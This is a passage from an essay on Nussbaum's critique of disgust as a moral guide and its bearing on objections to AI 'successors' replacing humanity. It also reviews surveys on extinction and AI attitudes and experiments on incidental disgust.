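The best-known defence of disgust in law before Kass came from Patrick Devlin, a British judge. In 1957 the Wolfenden Report recommended that Britain decriminalise homosexual acts between consenting adults. It relied on John Stuart Mill's principle that the law should leave people alone unless they harm others without their consent. In a 1959 lecture, Devlin answered that a society falls apart without a shared morality and may use the law to protect that morality. He argued that the law could forbid an act if it provoked intolerance, indignation and disgust in an ordinary reasonable person, "the man on the Clapham omnibus".

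Nussbaum replies that a society can share a morality of rights and liberties without policing anyone's private life. She also denies that disgust shows which acts endanger society. Interracial marriage and the mere presence of disabled people in public disgusted many people but endangered nobody. Racism, sexism and greed do real damage, but have often been too popular to provoke disgust. Kass's and Caplan's lists left out harms like these. Disgust at harmless things and its absence at harmful ones both push the likelihood ratio towards 1, but Nussbaum also chose her examples, so we can't tell from them how far.

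Nussbaum then goes through Kass's six examples and finds that most involve harm to someone who hasn't consented. Rape and murder obviously do. Sex with animals usually hurts the animal, and a daughter who is a minor cannot consent to incest. Cannibalism involves either killing a person or mutilating a corpse. Only the treatment of the corpse raises a question that Mill's principle might not settle, and she wants that question answered with arguments rather than a feeling. According to Benatar's review of *Hiding from Humanity*, she says later in the book that a ban on necrophilia has a better justification than disgust. If she is right, Kass's examples give no evidence that disgust detects wrongs that an ordinary concern with harm would miss.

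Nussbaum is less convincing about incest. Kass specified consensual incest between father and daughter, but Nussbaum treats the daughter as a child, so her reply doesn't cover adult daughters. She also claims that incest between an adult brother and sister typically does not disgust people, citing the lovers Siegmund and Sieglinde in Wagner's opera *Die Walküre*. But an audience's sympathy for opera characters is weak evidence of how people would react to a real couple. Kass can therefore still say that people's horror at adult incest goes beyond any harm they can point to.

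Nussbaum also asks where disgust would get its authority. Devlin thinks it comes from society, so disgust at least shows what a society values. Kass can't say this, because he thinks the culture is corrupt and wants repugnance to correct it. An evolutionary origin would not give the feeling moral authority either. Nussbaum guesses that Kass must think God or a wise nature implanted it, and observes that a state whose citizens disagree about religion can't make laws on that basis. Kass could reply that people trust many intuitions without knowing where they come from, but most of those intuitions don't have disgust's history of errors.

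Nussbaum objects to using disgust as a test of whether an act that harms nobody is wrong, but she does not want people to get rid of it. She told Sanchez that disgust remains a useful rule of thumb about danger, as when milk smells bad. She would still let the law protect people from a neighbour's stench, because in that case the disgust is itself the harm.

### What the second book adds

*From Disgust to Humanity* (2010) applies Nussbaum's theory to American constitutional law on sexual orientation. It proposes a "politics of humanity" in place of the "politics of disgust". In *Back Talk*, Smallwood's interview with her for *The Nation*, Nussbaum explained that citizens need equal respect for one another, and that this respect does not last unless they try to imagine other people as having projects much like their own. She said that people who learn that a relative is gay find it hard to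 go on thinking of gay people as slimy. First Things' *The Role of Digust in the Debate on Same-Sex Marriage* quotes her complaint that the politics of disgust treats one citizen's urge to vomit as a sufficient reason to deny another citizen basic entitlements.

In the new book, Nussbaum also gives a way to detect disgust behind a respectable argument. Some opponents of same-sex marriage said it would defile the marriages of heterosexuals. In talking to Smallwood, Nussbaum compared this to the complaint that admitting baseball players who used steroids to the Hall of Fame would devalue the achievements of honest players. But the same opponents did not think that a celebrity who married on a whim and divorced almost at once had tainted anyone else's marriage. She concluded from this inconsistency that a magical idea of taint lay behind their argument.

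### Whether disgust hides our humanity or acknowledges it

Nussbaum thinks disgust helps people hide from the fact that they are animals. The philosopher David Benatar doubts this, since a person disgusted by the human body may be acknowledging that humans are animals and finding it repugnant. If anything, he suggests, people hide by feeling so little disgust at most of what they are. He also points out that Nussbaum may not need the claim. Widespread disgust at interracial marriage was mistaken whether or not the people who felt it were hiding from anything, and such errors are enough to show that disgust is unreliable. This is probably the safest version of her argument, because it relies on the errors and not on a theory about the fear of death.

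Haldane (2008), in *Recognising Humanity*, objects to Nussbaum's division of emotions into good and bad ones for politics. He calls all of them "Janus faced". Disgust may express an irrational unease at being weak and mortal, but people may also feel it in defence of human status and in recognition of human imperfection. Grief and compassion, which Nussbaum favours, can be irrational or oppressive. A case that Nussbaum reports could illustrate disgust felt in defence of human status. In 1995 a federal court in Massachusetts held that a prison had violated its inmates' rights by making them live with overflowing chemical toilets. Anyone disgusted by those conditions was responding to an affront to human dignity. Nussbaum would say that the disgust inflicted on the prisoners was the harm, and that an observer could condemn it out of compassion. That seems right, but it does not show that the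 observer's disgust was mistaken.

Sanchez raised the related difficulty that many religions and philosophies encourage people to rise above their animal nature, so a state that is neutral between them can't declare that aspiration irrational. Nussbaum admitted to Sanchez that she should have faced this question more directly. She answered that the major religions at least tell people to embrace bodily life while they have it. But many believers also hope for a life without a mortal body, and her theory can't call that hope irrational without taking sides on religion.

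### Kahan on disgust at cruelty

The legal scholar Dan Kahan thinks liberals have been wrong to leave disgust to conservatives. He builds on William Miller's argument that people need disgust to oppose cruelty. In Kahan's example, as Plakias recounts it, a man who had committed a sadistic murder asked a court to return his property, including pornography and a photograph of the victim. The court refused, saying that returning it would offend basic decency. Kahan thinks almost everyone would agree with the decision, and that its only possible basis is that the request was disgusting.

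But a person could object out of indignation rather than disgust, because letting a murderer keep the photograph as a trophy would insult the victim and hurt her family. Nussbaum adds that people do not reliably feel disgust at cruelty, which crowds have often enjoyed, and that those who do feel disgust tend to direct it at the whole person rather than the act. She would rather condemn what racists do and leave room for them to change. She warns that disgust at terrorists easily spreads to Muslims in general. She says her own disgust at American politicians makes her daydream about moving to Finland, which does nothing to improve American politics.

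Kahan has two further replies. The first, from a 1998 article that Clark quotes, is that liberal language is too "morally antiseptic" to drive out the hierarchies that people build on disgust, so liberals who give up disgust may protect those hierarchies. The second is more troubling for Nussbaum. In a 2013 post for the Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan described his own disgust at the Crickett, a small working rifle marketed for children, after a five-year-old in Kentucky shot his two-year-old sister with one. He noted that swimming pools kill far more children and that liberals do not campaign against them. "We impute harm to what disgusts us," he wrote, and he thought this was true of liberals and conservatives alike. If so, indignation is less independent of disgust than Nussbaum's argument requires, because disgust may convince people that there is a harm to be indignant about.

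### Plakias and Kumar on when disgust fits

The philosopher Alexandra Plakias thinks Kass and his critics both misunderstand the role of disgust. They argue about whether it is evidence of wrongness, which assumes that people feel disgust first and judge afterwards. On her "response model", people first recognise that someone has broken a norm, and their disgust signals to others not to copy the violation. She thinks disgust is fitting when an act violates a norm that the disgusted person accepts and the violation is likely to spread by imitation. Disgust at unpunished cheating can therefore be fitting, but disgust at homosexuality is not, even for people who think it wrong, because sexual orientation does not spread by imitation.

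She concedes to Nussbaum that disgust at groups of people has led to atrocities, but denies that disgust has to be directed at people. Someone can find tax evasion disgusting without seeing the evader as less than human. She also distinguishes whether an emotion is good to feel from whether it represents its object correctly. Disgust could have terrible effects and still fit some of its objects.

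Plakias's defence gives Kass little support. If people recoil from replacement because they already judge it wrong, their recoil gives them no further evidence that it is wrong. Plakias allows that it can be evidence for onlookers, who learn from it that someone has judged an act to violate a norm. But an onlooker who has already heard the person say that replacement is wrong learns little more from seeing them recoil.

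The philosopher Victor Kumar reaches a similar position by a different argument. In *Foul Behavior* (2017), he argues that disgust fits cheating, dishonesty and exploitation because these wrongs pollute social life and spread through it. In an interview about the paper, *Foul Behavior with Victor Kumar* (2021), he said that he was not defending the wisdom of repugnance, and that disgust is no better or worse a guide than anger or sympathy. He agreed with Nussbaum that disgust endangers marginalised people, and had come to worry more about its effect on politics. But anger has also led to murder and genocide, and nobody concludes from this that people should stop feeling it.

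Fischer, in *Disgust as Heuristic*, is closer to Kass than either of them. He criticises Plakias's earlier account of social contagion and suggests that disgust can be evidence because it works as a moral heuristic, or rule of thumb. Rules of thumb tend to be reliable in situations like those in which people acquired them. Nobody acquired one for judging the replacement of their species, so even if Fischer is right about familiar wrongs, his account gives only weak support for treating repugnance at succession as evidence.

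If Kumar is right, some disgust about the replacement of humanity may be fitting. Suppose a company's leaders privately hoped for AIs to replace humanity while telling the public that they were building useful assistants. This would be dishonest and exploitative, and disgust would be a fitting response. But the disgust would be at the deception, so it would not be evidence about a replacement that everyone had openly chosen.

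### How far the critique applies to succession

Nussbaum's legal conclusion has little bearing on most forms of succession. It concerns acts that harm no one who has not consented, but a succession that killed or dispossessed people would harm them. A government could forbid it on Mill's harm principle without appealing to anyone's feelings. Her method of examining what thought a reaction contains is more useful here.

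Nussbaum's critique largely doesn't apply to grief. The narrator of *The Last Man* mourns poetry and laughter, which other people can value too, and his grief doesn't involve contamination. A successionist can answer him in the same terms, perhaps by saying that the successors would write their own poetry. Nussbaum thinks disgust makes this kind of reasoning together impossible. Haldane would point out that the grief may still be misplaced, but Nussbaum's case against disgust is not a reason to think so.

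Nussbaum's objection to disgust doesn't apply to indignation either, but indignation requires a wrongdoer and a victim. People would have good reason to be indignant at developers who risked everyone's lives without asking. If the replacement were slow and everyone had agreed to it, it is hard to say who the victim would be, so anyone who still felt indignant would have to explain who had been wronged.

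The critique applies in full to revulsion at machines as unclean or alien. Someone who feels that artificial minds would defile the Earth should be able to say what the defilement would consist of. An answer such as toxic waste or the destruction of forests is a claim about harm. If there is no answer, the feeling resembles the disgust of Devlin's bus passenger and deserves as little weight. The record of projective disgust is another reason for caution. If artificial minds turned out to have feelings, people who had called them vermin would have repeated the mistake made about earlier targets of such disgust.

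Yet on Rozin's account, machines are unlikely to disgust people, because they don't bleed or rot. Being alien would not make them disgusting either. Nussbaum rejects the anthropologist Mary Douglas's theory that people are disgusted by whatever violates their categories, partly because dolphins are anomalous, as mammals that live in the sea, yet nobody finds them disgusting. Brain tissue wired into a machine might well provoke disgust, but a planet of silent data centres would more probably provoke dread or a sense of emptiness. If so, Nussbaum's critique discredits only a small part of the repugnance at succession.

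It can be hard to tell which part, because disgust can shape the beliefs people offer as reasons, as Kahan noticed. A person who finds artificial minds repellent may become convinced that they would be cruel or unconscious, and then sincerely give this as the reason for objecting. The consistency test that Nussbaum used on the marriage argument can help. Suppose someone objects to AI successors because they would not share our values. Our biological descendants in ten thousand years may not share them either. If that doesn't trouble the person, the difference in values is not the whole objection. The rest could be disgust, but it could also be loyalty to kin.

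### Disgust as a motive for leaving biology behind

Nussbaum's theory could also count against successionists, though she does not draw this inference herself. If disgust expresses a wish not to be a mortal animal, then people who feel it strongly might welcome successors without animal bodies, such as uploaded minds, which would have no bowels and leave no corpses. Disgust would then be a source of enthusiasm for replacement, and it would be no more trustworthy in that role than as a source of horror at replacement.

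Nussbaum discusses a historical aspiration of this kind. After the First World War, the German writer Ernst Jünger praised a "new man" of steel, hard and fearless, in imagery that mixed machines with predatory animals. She interprets this as an attempt to throw off a humanity that had become too painful, and connects it with such men's disgust at women and Jews. The parallel with posthumanism is suggestive but loose. Jünger was glorifying soldiers, whereas most people who hope to upload their minds want to escape illness and death, not to dominate anyone. Nussbaum considers fear of real harm reasonable, and illness is a real harm.

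Technology could also weaken her argument. She told Sanchez that the desire to be nonanimal is irrational partly because we know we will never fulfil it. If uploading worked, some people would fulfil it. She would then have to rely on another idea from the same chapter, that beings who felt no horror of decay and death might have lost some of the value and beauty of human life. She says only that it isn't clear we would avoid this loss.

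None of this shows that disgust motivates successionists. Whether Sutton's stated reason for welcoming designed minds is sound doesn't depend on how he feels about the body. But an enthusiast could check for disgust by imagining successors who were wiser and happier than people but had bodies that leaked, aged and rotted as ours do. If they seemed much less worthy than the same minds in clean hardware, disgust at the body would probably explain some of the difference.

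## Surveys on human extinction and replacement

Researchers do not seem to have published any survey asking the public about the worthy-successor view, though it would be easy to test Sigal Samuel's guess that the average person would find it repugnant. They have instead asked about human extinction with nobody left afterwards, and about futures in which AI holds power while people are still alive. The answers vary more than critics of successionism tend to assume.

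### How bad people think extinction would be

The main study of extinction, *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019), builds on a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a bigger difference between peace and the 99% war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was bigger, because only the war that kills everyone ends human history. The study presented a version of this to 2,507 people, made up of members of the British and American public and Oxford students. It replaced the wars with an unnamed catastrophe and lowered 99% to 80% to make recovery more plausible.

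They first asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be "bad" or "not bad", and 78% chose "bad". On average, respondents felt strongly that humanity should prevent it, with a rating of 6.0 on a seven-point scale.

Larger samples then ranked the three outcomes from best to worst. Most people put no catastrophe first and the death of everyone last. Schubert and colleagues asked these people which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dead, or the one between 80% and 100% dead. They counted a person as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if the person chose the difference between 80% and 100%. Some groups read altered versions of the outcomes, and the shares who found extinction uniquely bad varied widely:

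| What respondents read about | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% or 100% of people die | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| 80% or 100% of zebras die | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| 80% or 100% of people become sterile | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| People die, with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| People die, but if any survive, humanity goes on to a very long and very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

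These percentages leave out anyone who gave a different ranking. Among all respondents, the British figures are 19% for the plain version and 67% for the very good future. Each altered version differed significantly from the plain one, except sterilisation in the American sample, which fell just short of significance.

Most people think human extinction would be very bad, but not everyone finds it uniquely terrible. Without prompting, people seem to think mainly of those who would die. Schubert wrote in a blog summary, *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Practical Ethics, 2019), that the judgement "wasn't particularly stable". In both countries, a few sentences about the long term doubled the share of people who found extinction uniquely terrible.

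The test is also demanding. In a world of eight billion people, a catastrophe that kills 80% causes 6.4 billion deaths. Extinction adds another 1.6 billion deaths and the loss of the whole human future. If every death counts equally, a person who finds extinction uniquely bad must think that losing the future is worse than 4.8 billion deaths. Someone who thought it as bad as three billion deaths would not count as finding extinction uniquely bad, even though they care about much more than the deaths. The low figures therefore don't show that most people hold what Torres calls an equivalence view, on which only the process of going extinct matters.

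The sterilisation version is the closest to a slow extinction without killing. But it still harms billions of people by depriving them, against their will, of the chance to have children, so a voluntary extinction would have been a cleaner test.

The version with the very good future is more relevant to succession but harder to interpret. Respondents read that humanity would live for a very long time without war, crime or sadness, and that extinction would mean the permanent loss of "all of human knowledge and culture". The majority who then found extinction uniquely bad may have minded the lost happiness, the lost culture or the absence of humans. Successors could be happy and keep the culture, but no version included them, so the study didn't measure how many people would still have objected if successors had replaced humanity.

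Another of its results gives successionists some support. Among the 183 Americans, those who expected a better future also tended to think extinction worse, with a correlation of 0.51. People therefore seem to care partly about how well the future goes, and successors could in principle make it go well.

People probably value more than the welfare of future people. In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues asked people to compare a humanity of a billion people at a time that lasts 300 years with one of a million at a time that lasts 300,000 years. Both total 300 billion years of life, and happiness was held constant. People preferred the smaller humanity that lasted longer. They seem to want humanity to continue, beyond wanting the people in it to fare well, and happier successors might not satisfy that wish. But 300,000 years is about as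 long as *Homo sapiens* has existed so far, so a respondent who pictured descendants changed beyond recognition may have been choosing a kind of succession without realizing it.

### Futures in which AI is in charge

Polls about AI have the opposite limitation, since the people in their scenarios survive. The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 Americans, chosen to represent the adult population, about the futures that AI companies describe as success. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that 67% took a negative view of a future run by AI, 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, and 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. Of those polled, 72% opposed legal rights for AI, and 65% opposed a world without work, with 20% in favour and 15% unsure. A majority of 58% said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing, and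 45% wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist.

Teslo fairly describes this as a rejection of "AI gone right". Blue Rose's respondents were judging futures in which humans had not been killed, so the poll is more useful here than the many polls about catastrophe. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a threat to human survival.

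Respondents were still judging handover, not succession. Teslo's explanation is that most people sense these futures would take away their control over their lives and the leverage they now have through their work and their place in institutions. In a world with no humans, nobody would be left to lose that control or leverage. Respondents also seem to distinguish between AI's power and its existence. In the poll, 59% rejected a world run by superintelligent AI but only 45% wanted no such agents, so at least 14% of the sample opposed rule by superintelligent AI but did not say they wanted none to exist.

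In *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, Ramamurti concludes from an earlier Blue Rose poll of 12,000 Americans that people want the gains from AI to be broadly and equally shared. Some of those who dislike a world without work may do so because they expect other people to own the robots, which is another reason not to treat opposition to an automated future as a judgment about the machines themselves.

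Other pollsters have found milder or more conditional opposition. The headline result of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026) was that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, which is hard to reconcile with 58% support for the stop button. People may find a button more tempting than a policy. In Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults, much of the opposition to superhuman AI would last only until someone proved it safe and controllable, so it was not opposition in principle. However, requiring control excludes most of what successionists hope for, since a worthy successor would not be under human control.

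ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from a think tank that generally favours new technology, criticised the framing of a different Blue Rose survey, published in March. Blue Rose's report led with the finding that 69% of Americans thought a superintelligent AI would be "mostly harmful", and gave less prominence to an almost even split between optimists (44%) and pessimists (41%) about AI's future. ITIF called the superintelligence question "a science-fiction hypothetical", and a question about the replacement of humanity would be even more hypothetical. ITIF's most serious complaint was about a political advertisement that Blue Rose showed respondents in the last part of the survey, which claimed that AI is projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. It says that this figure has no credible empirical basis, and that Blue Rose then measured how well the claim moved voters towards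 Democratic candidates. These charges against the March survey are serious, but they don't show that the November questions were slanted.

### Attitudes to sentient machines

Successionists usually want successors that are conscious, so it matters what people think of machines that can feel. The longest record of these opinions comes from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. The Sentience Institute, a non-profit that wants people to extend moral concern to more kinds of beings, asked the same 86 questions of a new sample of 1,099 to 1,344 American adults in each of 2021, 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2026.

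*What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports that in 2023, 69% of respondents supported a ban on sentient AI, 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans, and 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI. Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) reports that support for banning sentient AI was again 69% in 2026, and that 85% wanted AI to be subservient to humans. Between 2021 and 2026, the share who thought sentient AIs should be treated with respect fell from 75% to 64%, and support for standards to protect their welfare fell from 59% to 51%. *Americans Don’t Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It* (Gault, 2026) reports that the share who expected sentient machines to harm humans rose from 69% to 82% over the same period, and that support for legal rights stood at 31%. The institute would presumably have preferred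 the opposite trend, so it is unlikely to have biased the survey toward this one.

Support for a ban on sentient machines seems to be the result most relevant to succession, because machines that were never built could not replace us. But people can support the ban because they fear that sentient machines would displace us or because they fear that we would mistreat them. Most respondents thought such machines would deserve respect, so concern about mistreatment may be common.

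It is also doubtful that respondents were thinking about the beings the question described. Janet Pauketat, who led the project, said that the public resists giving sentient AIs moral standing "as if they were already here", although only 17% think that any current AI is sentient. Her colleague Jacy Reese Anthis told Gault that people no longer saw AI as science fiction, and he mentioned "slop" (low-quality AI content), data centres and lost jobs as sources of the bad feeling. If he is right, many people answered a question about sentient machines by thinking of the chatbots and companies they already disliked. Their answers may be reasonable as a forecast of who would build the successors, but they are weak evidence about whether worthy successors should replace us.

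The trend is also relevant to one of Caplan's tests, which discounts repugnance toward things people easily get used to. Americans have had five years to get used to AI, and on these measures they like it less than they did. *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) found that people who use AI more tend to accept it more, but this may be because people who already liked AI use it more. So far, there is little evidence that hostility to AI is only a reaction to novelty.

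### Objections that survive better machines

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School designed a survey to separate two kinds of resistance to AI. People may object because AI does a job badly, in which case the objection should fade as AI improves, or they may object on principle, however well AI does the job. The survey covered 940 occupations and collected 23,570 ratings from 2,357 American adults, who were each given ten occupations. They rated each one twice, first for AI as it is now and then for an AI that does the job better than humans and at lower cost. A separate scale measured moral repugnance, which Friis and Riley define as the perception that using AI for something is inherently wrong whatever the benefits. The Harvard Business School AI Institute summarises their working paper, *Performance or Principle* (2025), in *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*.

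Friis and Riley found that the public supported automating 30% of occupations with current AI and 58% with superior AI. Clerks and data entry keyers were typical of the jobs people were willing to give up once the machine was good enough. But 12% of occupations, such as clergy, childcare workers and therapists, stayed off limits because people thought automating them was morally repugnant.

This survey comes closest of those here to measuring repugnance in Kass's sense, and its method would suit succession well. Researchers could describe successors who are as wise and happy as anyone could wish, and see who still objects. The results can support either side. Most resistance to AI depended on how well the AI performed, so a successionist may expect most resistance to replacement to fade if the successors are good enough. A critic can answer that replacing humanity is much more like replacing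 a priest than a clerk, so people may still object however good the successors are.

I think the critic has the better analogy, but it is incomplete. People seem to be protecting a relationship in which one human being, such as a priest or childminder, attends to another. After succession, there would be no parishioners or children for a machine to fail. Someone who objects to robot priests because people need human ones has not yet given a reason against a world without people. And an objection that persists regardless of the benefits could be either a moral insight or a stubborn taboo.

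Eriksson and colleagues studied what influences such judgements. They asked 589 American adults to each rate a random 12 of 100 ways to use or treat AI. Five qualities together predicted very accurately how acceptable people found each one: how risky, beneficial, dishonest and unnatural it seemed, and how far it reduced accountability. Participants ticked the qualities before they rated acceptability, which may have encouraged them to make the two agree. If the same five qualities govern judgements about succession, then describing the successors as safe, honest and flourishing would remove most of the objections and leave unnaturalness, the objection Gonzalez-Arnal rejected in Midgley's case against chimeras.

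Something like this repugnance is widespread. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 59% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology will "cross boundaries that should not be crossed", and 64% agreed that doing so will make it too difficult to say what is human. Yet more of them expected it to make life better for the average person (45%) than worse (35%). Evidently, many people can sense a violation without concluding that using AI in science and technology is bad overall.

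### What a direct question would need

Torres came closest to asking about replacement itself, in a survey for philosophers and students that Daily Nous publicised. Some of its roughly 50 questions were about *Homo sapiens* becoming a posthuman species. Torres does not seem to have published the results. Psychologists have also asked people to judge mind uploading, but humanity continues to exist in the scenarios they used.

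The readers who took Torres's survey found it hard to answer, even though they were trained in this kind of question. One pointed out that the statement "A world without humanity would, all things considered, be good" could mean that such a world would be better than nothing or better than ours. Another chose "neither agree nor disagree" for perhaps most of the questions, because an honest answer required predictions that nobody is qualified to make. Members of the public answer polls about superintelligence in a few minutes, and most pick a side, but they may not have had an opinion before the pollster asked.

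Wording affects the answers to some survey questions more than others. When YouGov repeated a poll on whether AI might end humanity, it listed AI among eight other possible causes of extinction and dropped an earlier mention of AI's "profound risks", but the level of concern hardly changed. That poll asked how worried people were, which they could answer from how they felt. Schubert and colleagues asked people to compare outcomes that few had ever compared, and the share giving a particular answer went from 23% to 77% depending on the description. A question about succession would also call for an unfamiliar comparison, so its answers would be more sensitive to wording than YouGov's were.

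A good survey would therefore vary the description. Some respondents would read that humans die out and nothing follows, and others that conscious, happy successors keep human art and knowledge alive. Some would read that the change is violent, and others that it takes centuries and has everyone's agreement. The survey would also have to ask whether respondents believed the description. Someone who thinks no machine can be conscious will imagine an empty planet, whatever the text stipulates, and will be reacting with horror to final extinction. In AIMS, only 37% thought AIs belong in humanity's moral circle, so this problem could affect a large part of any sample.

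If 80% of respondents to such a survey still objected to the peaceful version with flourishing successors, that would settle Samuel's point about the average person. It would also matter politically, whether or not the objections are correct.

### What agreement among respondents can show

It would be much weaker evidence that succession is wrong. A simple model shows why. Suppose that, when no bias is at work, most people recoil from an act if and only if it is wrong. Suppose also that there is a probability *q* that some bias common to nearly everyone would make most people recoil from succession even if it were permissible. If succession is wrong, a majority will recoil in either case. If it is permissible, a majority will recoil with probability *q*. The likelihood ratio is then

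P(majority recoils | wrong) / P(majority recoils | permissible) = 1 / *q*

If *q* is one in five, the ratio is 5, and someone who began at even odds should move to 83%. If *q* is one half, the ratio is 2, and they should move to 67%. The number of respondents does not appear in the formula, so a poll of 20,000 people would measure the size of the majority more precisely than a poll of 2,000 but would not lower *q*. The model also favors the public's judgment, because it is built on the assumption that people judge perfectly as a group whenever they have no shared bias.

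There are good reasons not to set *q* low. People influence one another's attitudes. According to Gault, almost 70% of AIMS respondents said that most people who are important to them think AIs cannot have feelings. They have also seen the same films, and Anthis himself mentioned the Terminator. Every respondent belongs to the group that would be replaced, so favouritism towards humans could affect the entire sample.

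Researchers can lower *q* by finding the same reaction in people who don't share the suspected bias. *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, a set of five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China, found that people regard preventing extinction as a priority for society. A reaction that appears in both countries is unlikely to come from American films or Protestant theology. But comparing countries cannot rule out a bias that all humans have, and these studies were about extinction, not succession.

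Differences between respondents may be more informative than the size of the majority. Schubert and colleagues gave participants the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. In both the British and American samples, people who scored higher were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. This counts against the idea that only thoughtless people attach special importance to the end of humanity, although people who are good at puzzles can share a mistake too. If the same people also objected more strongly to replacement by flourishing successors, that objection would deserve more weight than its popularity alone could give it, whereas if they objected less, there would be reason to doubt it.

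## Experiments on whether disgust drives moral judgement

When someone recoils from an act and condemns it, the disgust may have caused the condemnation, or the person may have felt disgusted because they had already judged the act wrong. Observation alone can't distinguish these explanations, because the feeling and the judgement occur together in both cases. So psychologists induce incidental disgust, which comes from a source unrelated to the act, such as a bad smell in the room. If people then judge the act more harshly than a comparison group does, the disgust probably caused the difference.

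Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, distinguish three claims. The elicitation hypothesis is that judging an act wrong makes people feel disgust. The amplification hypothesis is that disgust makes people condemn a wrong act more severely. The bolder moralisation hypothesis is that disgust is enough to make people condemn an innocent act. Someone who dismisses the objection to replacing humanity as mere disgust needs something like moralisation to be true. Elicitation wouldn't be enough, because the disgust would then be a by-product of a judgement people had reached some other way, which is roughly Plakias's view.

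Some evidence suggests that wrongdoing elicits disgust. Landy and Goodwin describe experiments in which reading about a wrongdoing made people more likely to complete the fragment REVOL_ING as "revolting" and to choose a cleaning product as a parting gift. But people also say "disgusted" when they mean angry. In *On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality*, anger was the negative emotion most closely associated with judging something immoral. Disgust was mostly a response to signs of infection, even when someone was behaving well, as when a nurse changed an elderly patient's soiled sheets. Once the researchers separated immorality from exposure to germs, the link between immorality and disgust largely disappeared.

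### Hypnosis, a bad smell and a dirty desk

The first published experiment on incidental disgust used hypnosis. Wheatley and Haidt (2005), in *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe*, told 64 highly hypnotisable people to feel a sickening pang whenever they read a certain word, and to forget the instruction. The word was "take" for half of the groups and "often" for the rest. The participants then rated six acts, most of them plain misdeeds, from 0 to 100 for wrongness. Each story had two versions that differed only in a few words, so a corrupt congressman would either "take bribes from" the tobacco lobby or be "often bribed by" it. Among the 45 people who had forgotten the instruction, the average rating was 73.9 when a story contained their word and 64.7 when it didn't. The hypnosis had evidently worked, because when assistants invited everyone to "take" cookies, people with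 that trigger word took about half as many as the others.

A second experiment, with 63 usable participants, produced a smaller gap, 73.4 against 69.6. It also included a story about Dan, a student representative who picks discussion topics that appeal to both professors and students. Dan has done nothing wrong. His average rating was 2.7 from people whose word was absent from the story and 14 from people whose word was present. One participant wrote that Dan seemed to be "up to something", and another called him a "popularity-seeking snob". Others said that it just was wrong, without giving a reason.

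Many writers have since cited Dan as proof that disgust can create a moral judgement from nothing. The philosopher Joshua May thinks they exaggerate. In *Does Disgust Influence Moral Judgment?* (2014), he points out that 14 out of 100 is still close to "not at all morally wrong", so on average even the disgusted participants thought Dan had behaved acceptably. From an earlier draft of the hypnosis paper, he calculated that only about a fifth of them had rated Dan above 15, and just two above 65. When the stories were analysed separately, only two of the six in the first experiment and one of the seven in the second showed a statistically significant difference in moral ratings.

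Simone Schnall, Haidt and two colleagues published four experiments in 2008 that induced disgust without hypnosis, using a foul-smelling spray, a sticky desk with old food near it, the memory of a disgusting experience, and a scene from the film *Trainspotting* in which a drug addict searches a filthy toilet. May reports the spray results on a seven-point scale where lower numbers mean stronger condemnation. The average was 3.75 with no smell, 3.15 with a mild one and 3.18 with a strong one, so the strong smell had no more effect than the mild one. In the other three experiments, the effect appeared only among people who attend closely to their own bodies, such as those who notice at once when their throat is dry.

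For comparison, May cites an experiment on legibility. People rated a misdeed 7.54 out of 10 for wrongness when they read it in an easy font after three stories in a hard one, and 8.70 when they read it in a hard font after three stories in an easy one. He suggests that disgust may influence moral judgement about as much as a switch to a more readable font does. He acknowledges that the comparison is loose, since the scales and stories differ, but it is a useful corrective to claims about the "power" of disgust.

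### The pooled evidence

Landy and Goodwin gathered every experiment on incidental disgust they could find, published or not, and pooled 50 of them. The pooled effect was a Cohen's *d* of 0.11, meaning that the two groups' average ratings differed by 0.11 standard deviations (a measure of how spread out the ratings are). If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen disgusted participant has a 53% chance of judging more harshly than a randomly chosen participant from the comparison group. The chance would be 50% if disgust had no effect.

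Even 0.11 is probably too high, because researchers and journals tend to publish experiments that find an effect. The 31 published experiments had an average effect of 0.17, while the 19 unpublished ones had an average of 0.03. Among the published experiments, the small ones tended to show larger effects, a common sign that small experiments with weak results are missing. When Landy and Goodwin used a standard statistical method to fill in the missing results, it added ten hypothetical experiments and the average effect fell to −0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.10. That correction is a guess about unseen experiments, so it doesn't prove that the true effect is zero, but a large effect would be hard to reconcile with these figures.

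The 0.11 estimate may also be too high for another reason. Someone who has to work at a filthy desk may be annoyed with the experimenter, and someone watching *Trainspotting* may disapprove of the addict. Their harsher ratings might then come from disapproval they already felt, not from disgust. Landy and Goodwin think this problem affects most of the experiments, and they treat 0.11 as an upper bound.

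Some of their results give more support to the idea that disgust matters. In 13 experiments where people judged innocent acts like Dan's, the pooled effect was 0.21. Someone who talks of "mere disgust" needs this evidence more than any other. But here too the published experiments had a larger average effect (0.33) than the unpublished ones (0.14), and the unpublished average was not significantly different from zero.

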